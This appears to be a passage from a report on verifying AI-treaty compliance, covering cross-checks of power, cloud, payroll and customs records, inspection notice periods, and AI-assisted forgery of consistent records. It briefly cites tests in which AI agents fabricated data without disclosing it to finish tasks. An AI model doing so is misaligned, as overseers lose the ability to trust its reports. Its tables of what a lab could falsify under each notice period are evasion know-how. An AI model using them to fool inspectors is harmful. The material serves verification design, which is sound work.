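The second row would justify a visit to every building on the hosting bills, but not an accusation, because labs reserve power well before they need it. Machines that arrive in December also may not be running until March, so the inspector should match serial numbers and dates instead of year-end totals.

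Leasing makes chip purchases harder to trace. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom. Up to $42 billion in notes, or promises to pay Broadcom later, can cover the quarterly fees, and the agreement rules out paying any of that money in cash. An inspector who searched the parent company's bank statements for chip purchases would therefore not find those fees. The public copy of the agreement also omits the price of each group of chips, so the inspector would need the full lease and Broadcom's delivery records.

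The power bill may go to someone else too. Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to lease computing in data centers where partners secure the buildings and electricity and manage the sites. The chip company, the site manager and the lab would then each hold part of the evidence. An inspector would have to question more people, but forgery would be harder because more people would have to go along with it.

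### Cloud usage records against the job log

A cloud invoice may reveal little about what a lab did. A lab that reserved 2,000 accelerators for April may owe the same amount whether they ran all month or stood idle. The provider's usage records are more detailed and typically identify the account, the machine type, the location, and when each machine started and stopped.

The inspector first asks the provider to list every account connected with the lab, including those that share a payer, a contract or a login domain. An account that the lab didn't declare won't be in its customer portal. The inspector then converts both sets of records to accelerator-hours in one time zone and matches the provider's machine identifiers with those in the job log.

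Suppose the provider recorded 250 machines with eight accelerators each, running throughout April. They supplied 1,440,000 accelerator-hours. The lab's job log accounts for 1,320,000, including recorded idle time, which leaves a residual of 120,000. Sorting it by machine helps explain it:

- Fifteen machines don't appear in the job log at all. They supplied 86,400 accelerator-hours.
- The other 33,600 hours are spread over 235 machines, at about 36 minutes a day for each accelerator.

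Starting machines and loading software could explain the short gaps. The 15 missing machines are more suspicious. The lab may have used them for storage or testing outside the scheduler, but it may also have run a separate cluster with its own job log. The provider's records of network traffic and disk use could help distinguish these possibilities without exposing the lab's data.

If the job log contains more hours than the provider recorded, the lab may have another supplier. Large labs often have several. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to distribute its work among different clouds and four families of chips. An inspector would have to total the hours from all providers separately for each type of chip before subtracting the job log, since one chip may do several times as much work in an hour as another.

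As with power readings, the hours will still match if the lab gave an undeclared run a false label from the start.

### Payroll after a project has supposedly ended

Payroll leaves out the work of AI agents, which in mid-August came to 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organization. Payroll is more useful for testing a claim that a project has ended.

Suppose a lab says it closed a 40-person project on March 31, but in June it still charges 31 of those salaries to the project's budget. The finance department may have been slow to update its budget codes. The inspector can check whether the 31 people have new managers and which source code they have been editing since April. Performance reviews may be better evidence than budget codes, because employees who want a bonus have a reason to describe what they actually worked on.

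Contractors' invoices also often describe the work, and the contractor keeps a copy. The most informative invoices may come from data suppliers, which pay people to write or grade examples for training models. The lab's orders to these suppliers specify what the examples should teach. If the lab says that in March it stopped training agents to design experiments, but a supplier delivered 2,000 graded experiment plans a week until August, somebody may still have been using them. The lab might also have been committed to a minimum purchase, as Anthropic is with its cloud providers. The inspector could check whether anyone opened the files.

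Payroll companies and tax authorities can confirm who received a salary, but they rarely know which project a person worked on. The lab controls the record of project assignments and can edit it. The outside payroll and tax records are still useful as a list of people to interview, especially those who have recently left. A former employee exposed the fraud at Equity Funding before any examiner had found a false insurance policy.

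### Customs records and bank transfers

Governments can collect some of this evidence without a lab's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes using customs data to track shipments of AI hardware, and using financial intelligence to find payments that suggest an undeclared data center or training run. It classes both methods as needing little or no access to the suspected country.

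Later proposals focus more on what inspectors could compare customs data with. Scher and Thiergart would compare a chip count with verified work, and Krawec's hardware inventory would let inspectors match each shipment to a declaration. Without such a second record, customs data can show that 10,000 accelerators entered a country but not which lab uses them. Rented computing makes the lab even harder to identify, because the importer is the cloud company and its customers may change every month.

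### The limits of financial evidence

Money is interchangeable, so tracing a payment doesn't always show what it funded. A lab can pay for permitted work with an investor's cloud credits and spend the cash it saves on something else. Companies can also offset debts they owe each other. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic and, according to Zinner, may choose to collect them by reducing what it owes Anthropic under other agreements. Bank records would then show no repayment.

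Because prices are negotiated, it is hard to tell how much computing a sum of money bought. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss partly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it said costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. That sum would buy 1 billion accelerator-hours at an assumed price of $5 per hour, or 2 billion at $2.50. The difference of 1 billion hours is a thousand times the size of the prohibited run. An inspector should therefore ask suppliers for hours and serial numbers, and use the payments mainly to check that no supplier is missing.

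Honest companies can also value the same thing differently. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on September 30, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because the two sides measure from different positions, but a count of accelerators leaves much less room for judgment.

A lab can also move costs between affiliates. If one subsidiary rents the machines and another employs the researchers, each set of accounts may look normal on its own, so an inspector needs records for the whole group and for any company that works mainly for it. Iraq similarly hid purchases for its weapons program behind an import office.

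State programs may not pay market prices. Running 20,000 accelerators at 24 MW for 30 days takes 17,280 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $1.4 million at a market price of $80 per megawatt-hour. If a state utility charged $20, the bill would be about $350,000, and an inspector who assumed the market price would infer a load of only 6 MW. A ministry could also supply chips and electricity free while a university or the army paid the staff. Inspectors would then have to do the three-way match entirely in physical units, comparing accelerators imported, accelerators counted on site and megawatts measured at the cable.

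## Kalaye Electric and drug factories: how much notice lets records be altered

Inspectors have to visit the site to count accelerators or read a meter, and the lab usually learns of the visit beforehand. During the notice period, between the announcement and the inspectors gaining access, the lab can change what they will find. In 2003 Iran had about five months to do this at a workshop in Tehran.

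### Five months at Kalaye Electric

The Kalaye Electric Company occupied a small complex that was supposedly a watch factory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. In February 2003 Iran admitted that the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It said nobody had tested them with nuclear material anywhere in Iran.

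When IAEA inspectors visited in March, officials kept them out of one building, saying that it was used for storage and that they had no keys. In July Iran refused to let them take samples. It allowed sampling during a visit from August 9 to 12, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report from later that month. By then the premises looked considerably different. Iran said it was turning a storage facility into a laboratory, and the IAEA warned that the building work might make the samples less accurate.

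The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. The IAEA reported the results in November 2003 in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. On October 21 of that year, Iran had admitted testing centrifuges at the workshop with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The tests had used 1.9 kg of gas missing from two imported cylinders, a loss Iran had earlier blamed on leaking valves and summer heat.

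The particles alone did not prove that Iran had enriched uranium there. Iran said they had come from imported centrifuge parts, and it admitted to enriching uranium to only 1.2 percent, well below the 20 percent at which uranium counts as highly enriched. In early 2006 the IAEA was still investigating where some of the particles came from (IAEA, 2006). Iran was under other pressure to admit the tests. The IAEA's centrifuge experts had concluded that Iran could not have developed its machines without testing them with gas, and the agency's board had given Iran until the end of October to cooperate.

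The workshop's centrifuges also survived. In early October Iran told inspectors that it had scrapped them, but they were in storage elsewhere in Tehran, and the inspectors examined them at the end of the month. No detailed technical reports of the tests were available, but the person who had run the research provided personal notebooks. An inspector at an AI lab should likewise ask researchers for their own notes, which an administrator altering the official records could easily overlook.

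In July 2003 the IAEA found evidence of an even older experiment in waste, which contained a uranium compound that Iran's declarations could not explain. Iran then admitted that a laboratory, which no longer existed, had made the compound around 1990 from uranium Iran had reported as lost in processing.

### Ranbaxy's test dates

Drug factories leave less physical evidence of this kind because much of the proof that they tested their products properly is on paper. In May 2013 the US subsidiary of Ranbaxy, India's largest drug company, pleaded guilty to seven felonies, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). It agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

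Some of the false records concerned stability tests, which measure how long a drug lasts. The manufacturer stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals over many months. CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* reports that Ranbaxy admitted giving the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) false test dates in 2006 and 2007. It had done some tests weeks or months later than it reported, and others on the same day or within days of each other when they should have been months apart. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* adds that samples had waited in a refrigerator for unknown periods, so the storage conditions were wrong too.

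The measurements may have been genuine, so testing the numbers for signs of fabrication might have revealed nothing. An examiner could have found that the dates conflicted with the testing instrument's clock, provided they reached the instrument before anyone changed its records.

### Short-notice inspections in India

The FDA normally inspected American drug plants unannounced but gave foreign plants weeks or months of notice. In January 2014 it began a pilot program in India that cut the notice to one business day or less, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.

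The journalist Katherine Eban (2019) describes the trial's first unannounced inspection, at a Ranbaxy plant. The FDA had planned it for a Monday, but an official feared that the news had leaked and moved it to Sunday morning. Two investigators found dozens of workers backdating forms for staff training, laboratory analysis and cleaning, and a notebook that listed the documents they still had to forge.

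So the plant had more warning than the FDA meant to give it, and even a few days mattered. One FDA investigator told Eban, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building." Under the old system, companies had helped arrange the investigators' travel, and hotel staff had passed their itineraries around the industry. For the trial, the FDA booked travel through the US embassy.

According to Eban, the share of inspections that led to the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60 percent during the trial. That would be a rise from, for example, 20 in every 100 inspections to about 32. The finding, "official action indicated", means the problems were serious enough to justify regulatory action.

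The figure is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of notice. The FDA may have chosen more suspicious plants or sent stricter investigators after the Ranbaxy case. GAO reports that the FDA ended the trial in August 2015, partly because it lacked a sufficient protocol or criteria for evaluating the results.

Staff can sometimes falsify records without any advance notice. *FDA Form 483s From India* (Brennan, 2015) reviewed 50 FDA inspection reports and found cases of staff altering official documents in front of an inspector.

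The FDA began a better-designed trial in March 2022, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). It compares inspections announced at least eight weeks ahead with "unannounced" ones, which can come with up to 72 hours' notice. By May 2024 the FDA had started 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. It plans about 250 of each type and expects the final evaluation to take several years. Because 72 hours is long enough to backdate records, the results may understate the benefit of giving no notice at all.

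The FDA has expanded unannounced foreign inspections without waiting for those results. In fiscal 2023 it still announced nearly 90 percent of its foreign inspections in advance, according to Fortune (2024). In May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits abroad, and RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that it made more of them in those two countries than the year before. The FDA also said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign plants had been warned, so notice evidently doesn't let a plant hide everything.

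### Notice under arms-control agreements

Arms-control inspectors have worked under very different rules:

| Inspection | Notice before access |
|---|---|
| IAEA complementary access under the Additional Protocol | At least 24 hours, or two hours for another place on a site that inspectors are already visiting; less in exceptional cases |
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | At least 12 hours before the team enters the country, then up to 108 hours before it gets inside the site |
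| UNSCOM in Iraq | None required |

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA complementary access, which is the right to enter places beyond those it routinely inspects within a day. Iran did not accept the protocol until November 2003, so at Kalaye Electric the IAEA relied on Iran's promise of transparency.

A challenge inspection takes place when one member of the convention accuses another of breaking it. With the minimum notice, the deadlines run as follows:

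| Hours after the accused state learns of the inspection | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors arrive in the country |
| 24 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the site's perimeter |
| 120 | Inspectors get inside |

The state can therefore have five days to prepare. Recording vehicles helps stop it from driving away drums of chemicals, but it would not stop an AI lab from deleting a file. An equivalent rule for AI would have to require a record of changes to the lab's data as well as of traffic through its gates.

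The challenge procedure also requires a government willing to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that challenge inspections have gone unused when a great power protects the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. This would remove the need for an accuser, but a lab that could see its own unusual readings might guess that inspectors were coming.

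UNSCOM had much stronger rights because the Security Council had ordered Iraq, after the Gulf War, to give it immediate access. The IAEA had similar rights there and reported that it had carried out the vast majority of its inspections without prior announcement (IAEA, 2003). States negotiating an AI treaty would probably not accept such terms voluntarily.

### What an AI lab could change in the time available

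Nobody has measured how quickly an AI lab could falsify its records, so the table below is based on reasoning. It assumes that the lab owns its data center, starts changing records only when it receives notice, and cannot persuade outsiders to help.

| Notice | What the lab could plausibly bring into agreement | What it probably could not | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | The job log and its usage totals | Logs on every machine, backups, finance records | A few administrators can edit one database, but the edits leave fresh traces and other departments have their own records |
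| One day | Also many machine logs and the lab's own power and monitoring archives | Separately controlled backups, records of outside payments | Software can edit many files quickly, but getting more people to cooperate takes longer |
| Five days | Also maintenance tickets, project budgets and staff explanations | Off-site backups, and convincing checkpoints if little computing is available | Departments have time to coordinate, but genuine training results require computation |
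| Thirty days | Most records under the lab's control, perhaps including checkpoints from a substitute job | Utility readings, cloud providers' usage records, suppliers' ledgers, commitments lodged earlier | Many traces have expired, but outsiders still hold their own records |

AI agents could shorten these times by finding and editing related entries faster than people can. They would help much less with altering a backup that an outside firm controls. Under a treaty between states, the inspected state may be able to alter the utility's readings too.

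Longer notice also helps a lab that just lets its software delete old data. Suppose a hidden run ended ten days before notice, and the monitoring software keeps samples for 15 days. When notice arrives, samples from the last five days of the run still exist. With one day's notice, the inspector can still get four days of samples. With five days' notice, the last samples have just expired.

A larger lab also needs less notice. To replace the 720,000-accelerator-hour hidden run in the earlier example with a genuine, permitted one, the lab would need 30 days on 1,000 accelerators but only three on 10,000. It could then show real checkpoints with false dates. An inspector should therefore examine electricity use during the notice period as carefully as use before it.

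Destroying records is much quicker than altering them so that they agree with each other. Two hours may be enough to delete a month of research agents' transcripts. Short notice therefore protects better against a coordinated false account than against missing files.

The table also assumes that the lab had not prepared. If the lab had falsely labeled the run from the start, it would have little left to change, and even an unannounced visit would not help.

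### Why inspectors give notice

Surprise can make an inspection less safe and less productive. GAO reports that, for safety, the FDA now sends two investigators on each unannounced visit in its trial, whereas most inspections used to need only one. On one early visit, investigators found that the plant had gone out of business, and on another, staff said they were not ready for an inspection. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) also mentions unreliable transport and restricted zones where investigators need an escort. Surprise inspections of data centers could have similar problems, because the sites have high-voltage equipment and inspectors may need the lab's engineers to find the right cable or database.

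Confidentiality is harder to arrange at short notice. In August 2003 Iran said it was open to unannounced inspections but wanted guarantees for its military and strategic secrets, according to RFE/RL (2003). An AI lab would reasonably want to protect its models and its customers' data. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state remove sensitive papers from offices and log off computers before inspectors enter, but an AI treaty that copied this rule would let a lab withhold most of the evidence.

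Foreign inspectors also need the host country's consent. During the first Indian trial, Indian officials complained that the FDA was inspecting plants without Indian inspectors present, according to FDAnews' *India Not Getting Advance Notice of Inspections, Officials Charge*. The FDA denied this. In China, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security slowed the second trial. If inspectors need a visa for each visit, the application gives the government notice.

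Inspectors living near a large data center could enter at short notice without revealing their plans through visas or hotel bookings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. But a lab may use many sites, including rented ones, and inspectors could not live beside them all.

### Freezing the records first

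An agreement could give the lab time to receive inspectors without giving it the same time to change its records. When the lab received notice, it would have to stop routine deletion, make protected copies of specified records, and deposit commitments to those records with an outsider. The inspectors could then wait a day for an escort and still check later whether the records had changed.

The lab could not copy all its records instantly. Reading the 240 petabytes of storage that Meta used for Llama 3, at its sustained speed of 2 terabytes a second, would take about 33 hours. The lab should therefore start with records that are small or disappear quickly, and copy checkpoints later. Before notifying the lab, the inspector should also ask cloud companies and backup firms to preserve their copies, if they can keep the request secret.

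A commitment made after notice would not reveal an edit made a few minutes before it. With regular commitments, such as the nightly ones described earlier, the lab could change only the entries made since the last one without detection. The agreement has to specify which systems the commitments cover, or the lab could leave out a second job log.

A commitment also can't restore a deleted file. For the most important records, the lab could regularly send encrypted copies to an outside keeper, who could not read them because only the lab would hold the key. The lab could not change the copies after sending them. During an inspection, the lab would have to supply the key for the records the inspector selected. If it refused, the inspector could not read them but would know which records the lab was withholding.

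## A trial dataset invented by GPT-4 and the cost of a consistent forgery

AI could shorten the time a lab needs to prepare a false account, because a language model can invent records in minutes. In an early demonstration, reported in November 2023, the Italian researchers Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to make up the data for a clinical trial.

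The imaginary trial compared two kinds of cornea transplant in 160 men and 140 women with keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. The data favored one of the operations, but according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), a real trial with 77 patients had found in 2010 that the two gave similar results for up to two years.

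### What statisticians found in the file

The journal *Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data. They found that some patients' names did not fit their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eye test results from before surgery were unrelated to those from after it.

Wjst, another researcher who got the file from the Italian team, used a short script to find more problems and described them in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* No values were missing, which is rare in a real trial. Surgeons had supposedly performed planned operations on weekends, and suspiciously many patients were 17. But Wjst had not expected a strong correlation between the eye tests before and after surgery, so its absence did not count as a flaw. An examiner of trial data or job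 logs has to know the subject well to say which columns should be related.

Wjst also pointed out that the trial would have no entry in any study registry and no backup copy of its data, problems that better numbers would not have solved.

The experts disagreed about how worrying the experiment was. In Hanson's *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, Wilkinson said every GPT dataset checked so far had been "pretty poor", and that most people who fake data lack the skill to ask for anything better. Taloni replied, in effect, that the team had used one simple prompt, and that a real forger could find the flaws and have the model fix them.

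In November 2024, Taloni, Coco and colleagues tested this with a newer model, GPT-4o, and reported the results in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025). They first had it produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. The datasets failed 103 of 304 checks. They then gave a customized version of the model detailed instructions based on those failures. Its 12 datasets failed only 14 of 304 checks, and four of them passed as authentic.

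Honest data can fail some checks too. If each check had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 304 checks would produce about 15 failures by chance, so the number of failures might no longer distinguish the improved datasets from real ones. The kind of failure could still distinguish them, since the other eight datasets had suspicious distributions or other problems. The researchers also knew exactly which checks the data had to pass. An inspector of an AI lab should therefore expect any statistical test to lose much of its value once it is published, and should keep some tests private.

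### How well detectors do against newer models

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, and later studies have covered a wider range of records. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had AI models write more than 1,100 research papers with invented results, then trained a detector on the tables. The detector uses a language model to compare how predictable the digits and headings are. Fabricated tables tend to have ordinary headings but unusual digits, and neighboring values are less consistent with each other than in real tables.

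The researchers scored the detector by the chance that it ranks a random fabricated paper as more suspicious than a random genuine one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It scored 0.987 on papers by GPT-4o, which had also written the false papers in its training data. On papers by GPT-5.2, which it had not seen before, the score fell to 0.883. A detector may therefore be noticeably worse at catching forgeries by models newer than those it was trained on. Three doctoral students scored 0.66, though they had the harder task of judging single tables.

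General-purpose AI models have been less reliable as detectors. In one test in *BadScientist* (2025), OpenAI's o3 flagged 81.6 percent of fabricated papers but also 44.9 percent of genuine ones. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) gave AI agents a paper to review in which every measurement ended in the same digit. Only one combination of software and model, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, noticed. Newer models may well do better, but an inspector should test them on known forgeries before relying on them.

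Fake documents such as invoices are even harder to detect. Fu, Yan and colleagues (*Beyond Natural Images*, 2026) tested nine existing detectors on document images, half of them real and half made or edited by AI. The best averaged 70.2 percent accuracy, and a detector that the researchers trained on documents averaged 85.3 percent. But when AI had edited a document created on a computer, as most invoices are, the trained detector was right 65.6 percent of the time for one editing model and 50.0 percent, no better than guessing, for another. The best of the nine existing detectors did worse than guessing for both.

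*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that publicly available image models could imitate the look of identity documents but not the structural and forensic features that examiners check. The two results are compatible, because passports have security features and ordinary invoices have almost none. This is another reason to get invoices from the supplier instead of judging the lab's copies by eye.

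For system logs the evidence is mixed:

- *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares a simulated scheduler log with a public record from a real cluster. Changing how 3.6 percent of the simulated jobs ended would have made the mix of endings identical. This compares only one property at a time, however.
- Sehgal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSynth*, generated traces of an operating system's activity and used them to replace half the training data of a program that predicts the next event. For a calculation-heavy task, its score hardly changed, from 89.8 to 87.2 percent. For a storage benchmark it fell from 69.3 to 40.8 percent. Their generator was small, so a larger one might do better.
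- *SLS-Bench* (2026) describes logs of system failures that GPT-5.2 helped simulate. Its developers could compare the form and variety of messages with real logs from 14 systems, but found ambiguity and conflicting signals harder to measure. An examiner would want to look at those in particular.

Safety training would not stop a lab from using AI this way. In a benchmark cited in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), models were more likely to help with research misconduct when the request was less explicit, and an AI lab could train its own model not to refuse. The same paper cites tests in which AI agents fabricated data without disclosing it when they could not otherwise finish a task, so some false records at a lab could come from agents that had not been told to fabricate anything.

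### Four costs of a consistent forgery

A forgery that survives every comparison has four costs, and AI reduces them very unequally:

| Cost | What the forger has to do | How much AI reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Invent or alter the false entries | A great deal |
| Agreement | Make every affected record fit the others | A great deal, for records the lab controls |
| Outsiders | Bribe, pressure or deceive the people who keep other records | Little, except by helping to break into their computers |
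| Physical facts | Supply the energy, hardware and computing that the false story requires, or hide what it leaves out | Very little |

The cost of agreement used to grow quickly with the number of record systems. With n systems, an examiner can compare

n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs, so six systems have 15. If checking one pair for one day took a person an hour, making the records of a 30-day run agree would take 450 hours, or about 11 working weeks. Equity Funding used computers to avoid this kind of clerical labor, and AI agents can now work on all the pairs at once.

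*OrgForge*, a program built for a legitimate purpose, gives an idea of how little labor and money it now takes to produce records that agree with one another. Flynt (2026) wrote it alone and without outside funding to generate realistic company records for testing AI tools. In one run it simulated a company that started with 41 employees and produced 4,788 documents covering 60 days, including 3,158 chat threads, 552 emails and 8 invoices. Ordinary software keeps a single list of events, and language models only put those events into words. The software also gives each employee a separate clock, so nobody answers a message before receiving it. A related dataset, *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), adds login and access records.

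In ten test incidents, the documents scored an average of 0.996 out of 1 for fidelity to the list of events. Language models working only from a written summary of each incident scored about 0.54. When each model could read the documents already written, the documents agreed with one another more often but were hardly any more accurate, because errors spread from one to the next. These shared errors make the documents a bad test dataset, but they might not matter to a forger.

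An AI lab would have a harder task than Flynt, whose company had no real past. The lab would have to fit its false entries into genuine records full of failed jobs, slow clocks and half-finished tickets. It would also not control every record. Suppose it controls four of the six systems (job logs, network, storage and backups), while the utility keeps the power readings and a cloud provider keeps its own usage records. The 15 pairs then divide as follows:

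- Six pairs are between two of the lab's own systems. The lab can make these agree by rewriting both records.
- Eight pairs are between a lab system and an outsider's. The lab can adjust only its own side, and has to know or guess the outsider's figures.
- One pair is between the two outsiders' systems, and the lab can change neither.

AI makes the first group easy to forge. It helps with the eight mixed pairs only if the outsiders' figures allow an innocent explanation, which is another reason for inspectors to withhold those figures until the lab has made its declaration.

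### Why outsiders and physical facts stay expensive

A language model can write a persuasive letter to a utility, but the utility's staff would still have to agree to falsify a meter archive. Each person the lab approaches may refuse, ask for more money later or tell someone. To avoid asking, the lab could use AI to impersonate a record keeper or break into the keeper's computers. The tests for common control should catch some impersonation. A break-in is more worrying, because the keeper would give a false answer in good faith. But the intruder would also have to change the keeper's backups, bills and customer correspondence, without knowing what else the keeper had on paper.

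Physical facts are different because writing can't change them. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of language models in honeypots, which are decoy computers that security teams set up to attract intruders. A model can invent convincing files and replies to commands, but it cannot supply the timing of a real machine or the traffic that a real program would send, so a capable intruder can still recognize the decoy. An inspector of an AI lab can look for the same kinds of evidence.

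Suppose the lab covers the earlier hidden run of 720,000 accelerator-hours with a genuine, permitted run of the same size. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, the cover run would cost $1.8 million, a trivial amount for a company that spends billions on computing. At 1.2 kW per accelerator, it would also use 864 megawatt-hours of electricity. The meter would record 1,728 megawatt-hours for the two runs, and the lab would still have to account for the other 864. It could do the cover run at another site, but that site would have its own meter and probably a landlord, whose records would also have to match.

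The main drawbacks of a physical cover are therefore that it takes time and machines and leaves further evidence. AI can reduce the computing that a piece of research needs, which makes the original run easier to hide, but it can't undo the use of electricity that has already passed through a meter.

### Five independent sources or one

If n independent sources each have a chance p of exposing a lie, the chance that at least one does so is

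1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five independent sources each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a fabrication, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. The 30 percent is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real chance for any record system at an AI lab, but the example shows that several mediocre sources can be much more effective together than any one of them alone.

The formula fails if one party controls the sources, because whoever makes the first one agree with the lie can do the same to the rest:

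| Who controls the five sources | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| Five separate parties | 83% |
| One party controls three, separate parties control the other two | About 66% |
| One party controls all five | About 30% |

The last figure treats the five as a single source. It could be too high, since a careful forger with access to everything might leave nothing to find, or too low, because each additional forged record is another chance to make a mistake.

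An inspector usually can't be certain about control. If there is a 20 percent chance that one party secretly controls all five sources, the overall chance of exposure is

0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 30% ≈ 73%

A sixth independent source would raise the original 83 percent to 88 percent, but a sixth source under the same control would add almost nothing. An inspector with time for one more request would usually learn more from a rough record held by a new keeper than from a detailed one held by a keeper already on the list.

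More sources also bring more false alarms. If each of the five has a 5 percent chance of appearing to contradict an honest lab, at least one will do so 23 percent of the time. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya warns that a cheat has less to fear if it can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction, but that the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya suggests testing the system for common false alarms and agreeing beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

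Cankaya also borrows a rule from cryptography, that cheating is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

The penalty has to be a little over 1.2 times the gain if the chance of detection is 83 percent, and more than 3.3 times the gain if the chance is 30 percent. Common control can thus undermine an agreement even if its penalties stay the same.

### What a daily commitment adds

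Commitments make it harder again to forge records that agree, because the lab can't wait to see what it needs to match. A common type of fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so a year of nightly fingerprints for one record system is about 12 kilobytes. An outsider could guess a short entry such as "idle" and test it against the fingerprint, so the lab adds a random number to each entry before fingerprinting it.

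Months later, an inspector can ask for a particular entry and check that it matches the fingerprint. If the lab arranged the entries in a tree of fingerprints, it can prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million by supplying about 20 other fingerprints, without revealing the whole log.

A lab that wanted to pass off its March run as maintenance could therefore not wait until July to falsify its logs, however quickly AI agents could rewrite them. It would have had to choose its false story in March and put it into every committed record the same day, before knowing what an inspector would ask. If the utility and the cloud provider also lodged daily fingerprints, they would have had to join the deception in March too.

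The outsider should accept only one fingerprint per system per day, because a lab that lodged fingerprints for several versions of its records could later produce whichever version suited it. The lab could also claim to have lost a file, so an agreement should make it a breach to lodge a fingerprint without keeping the records behind it.

Like a backup, a commitment does not make the original entry true. A matching fingerprint shows only that the lab has not changed the entry since March. An inspector who took the match as confirmation that the entry is true would be worse off than one with no fingerprint.

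Fingerprints are stronger evidence when the lab doesn't choose what goes into them, as in Cankaya and colleagues' design for fingerprinting network traffic. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In the broader system Cankaya proposes, switching off the monitoring devices would leave a gap in the fingerprints, so a cheater would have to make the devices produce false fingerprints that could survive later checks.

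### A state that can afford every cost

A government could probably overcome all four obstacles. In Cankaya's worst case, it colludes with all its domestic companies, so five domestic sources would provide little more evidence than one. The government could also build a copy of the monitoring system and practice on it in secret. And if it believed that secret AI research would give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, perhaps no realistic penalty would outweigh the gain.

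Money doesn't guarantee silence. Suppose 50 people know about the deception and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent a year. These numbers are only illustrative, and the rate may be much lower in a state that can threaten people's families, but Hussein Kamel defected from Iraq, which was such a state.

AI weakens this reply, because agents can replace clerks like those who forged Equity Funding's policy files. If AI cut the number of people who knew from 50 to 10, the yearly chance of a disclosure in the example would fall to about 10 percent. Most of those remaining would be the people needed for the outside records and the physical facts, such as utility staff, electricians and the technicians who install the machines. Inspectors should therefore make sure that these people, as well as researchers,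 have a safe way to report.

The other reply is that a government cannot change fingerprints it has already lodged abroad, or the ledgers of foreign chip suppliers. And as Cankaya points out, inspectors need to catch a covert cheat only once. In practice they may need more than one mismatch, since a government can call the first a fault, but a third or fourth would be much harder to explain.

Past commitments are most useful if they began before the government decided to cheat. Negotiators should therefore ask labs to start lodging fingerprints of their records during the talks, which would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets. A government that was already planning to cheat would lodge fingerprints of false records from the first night, so inspectors would still need insiders and sources beyond its control.
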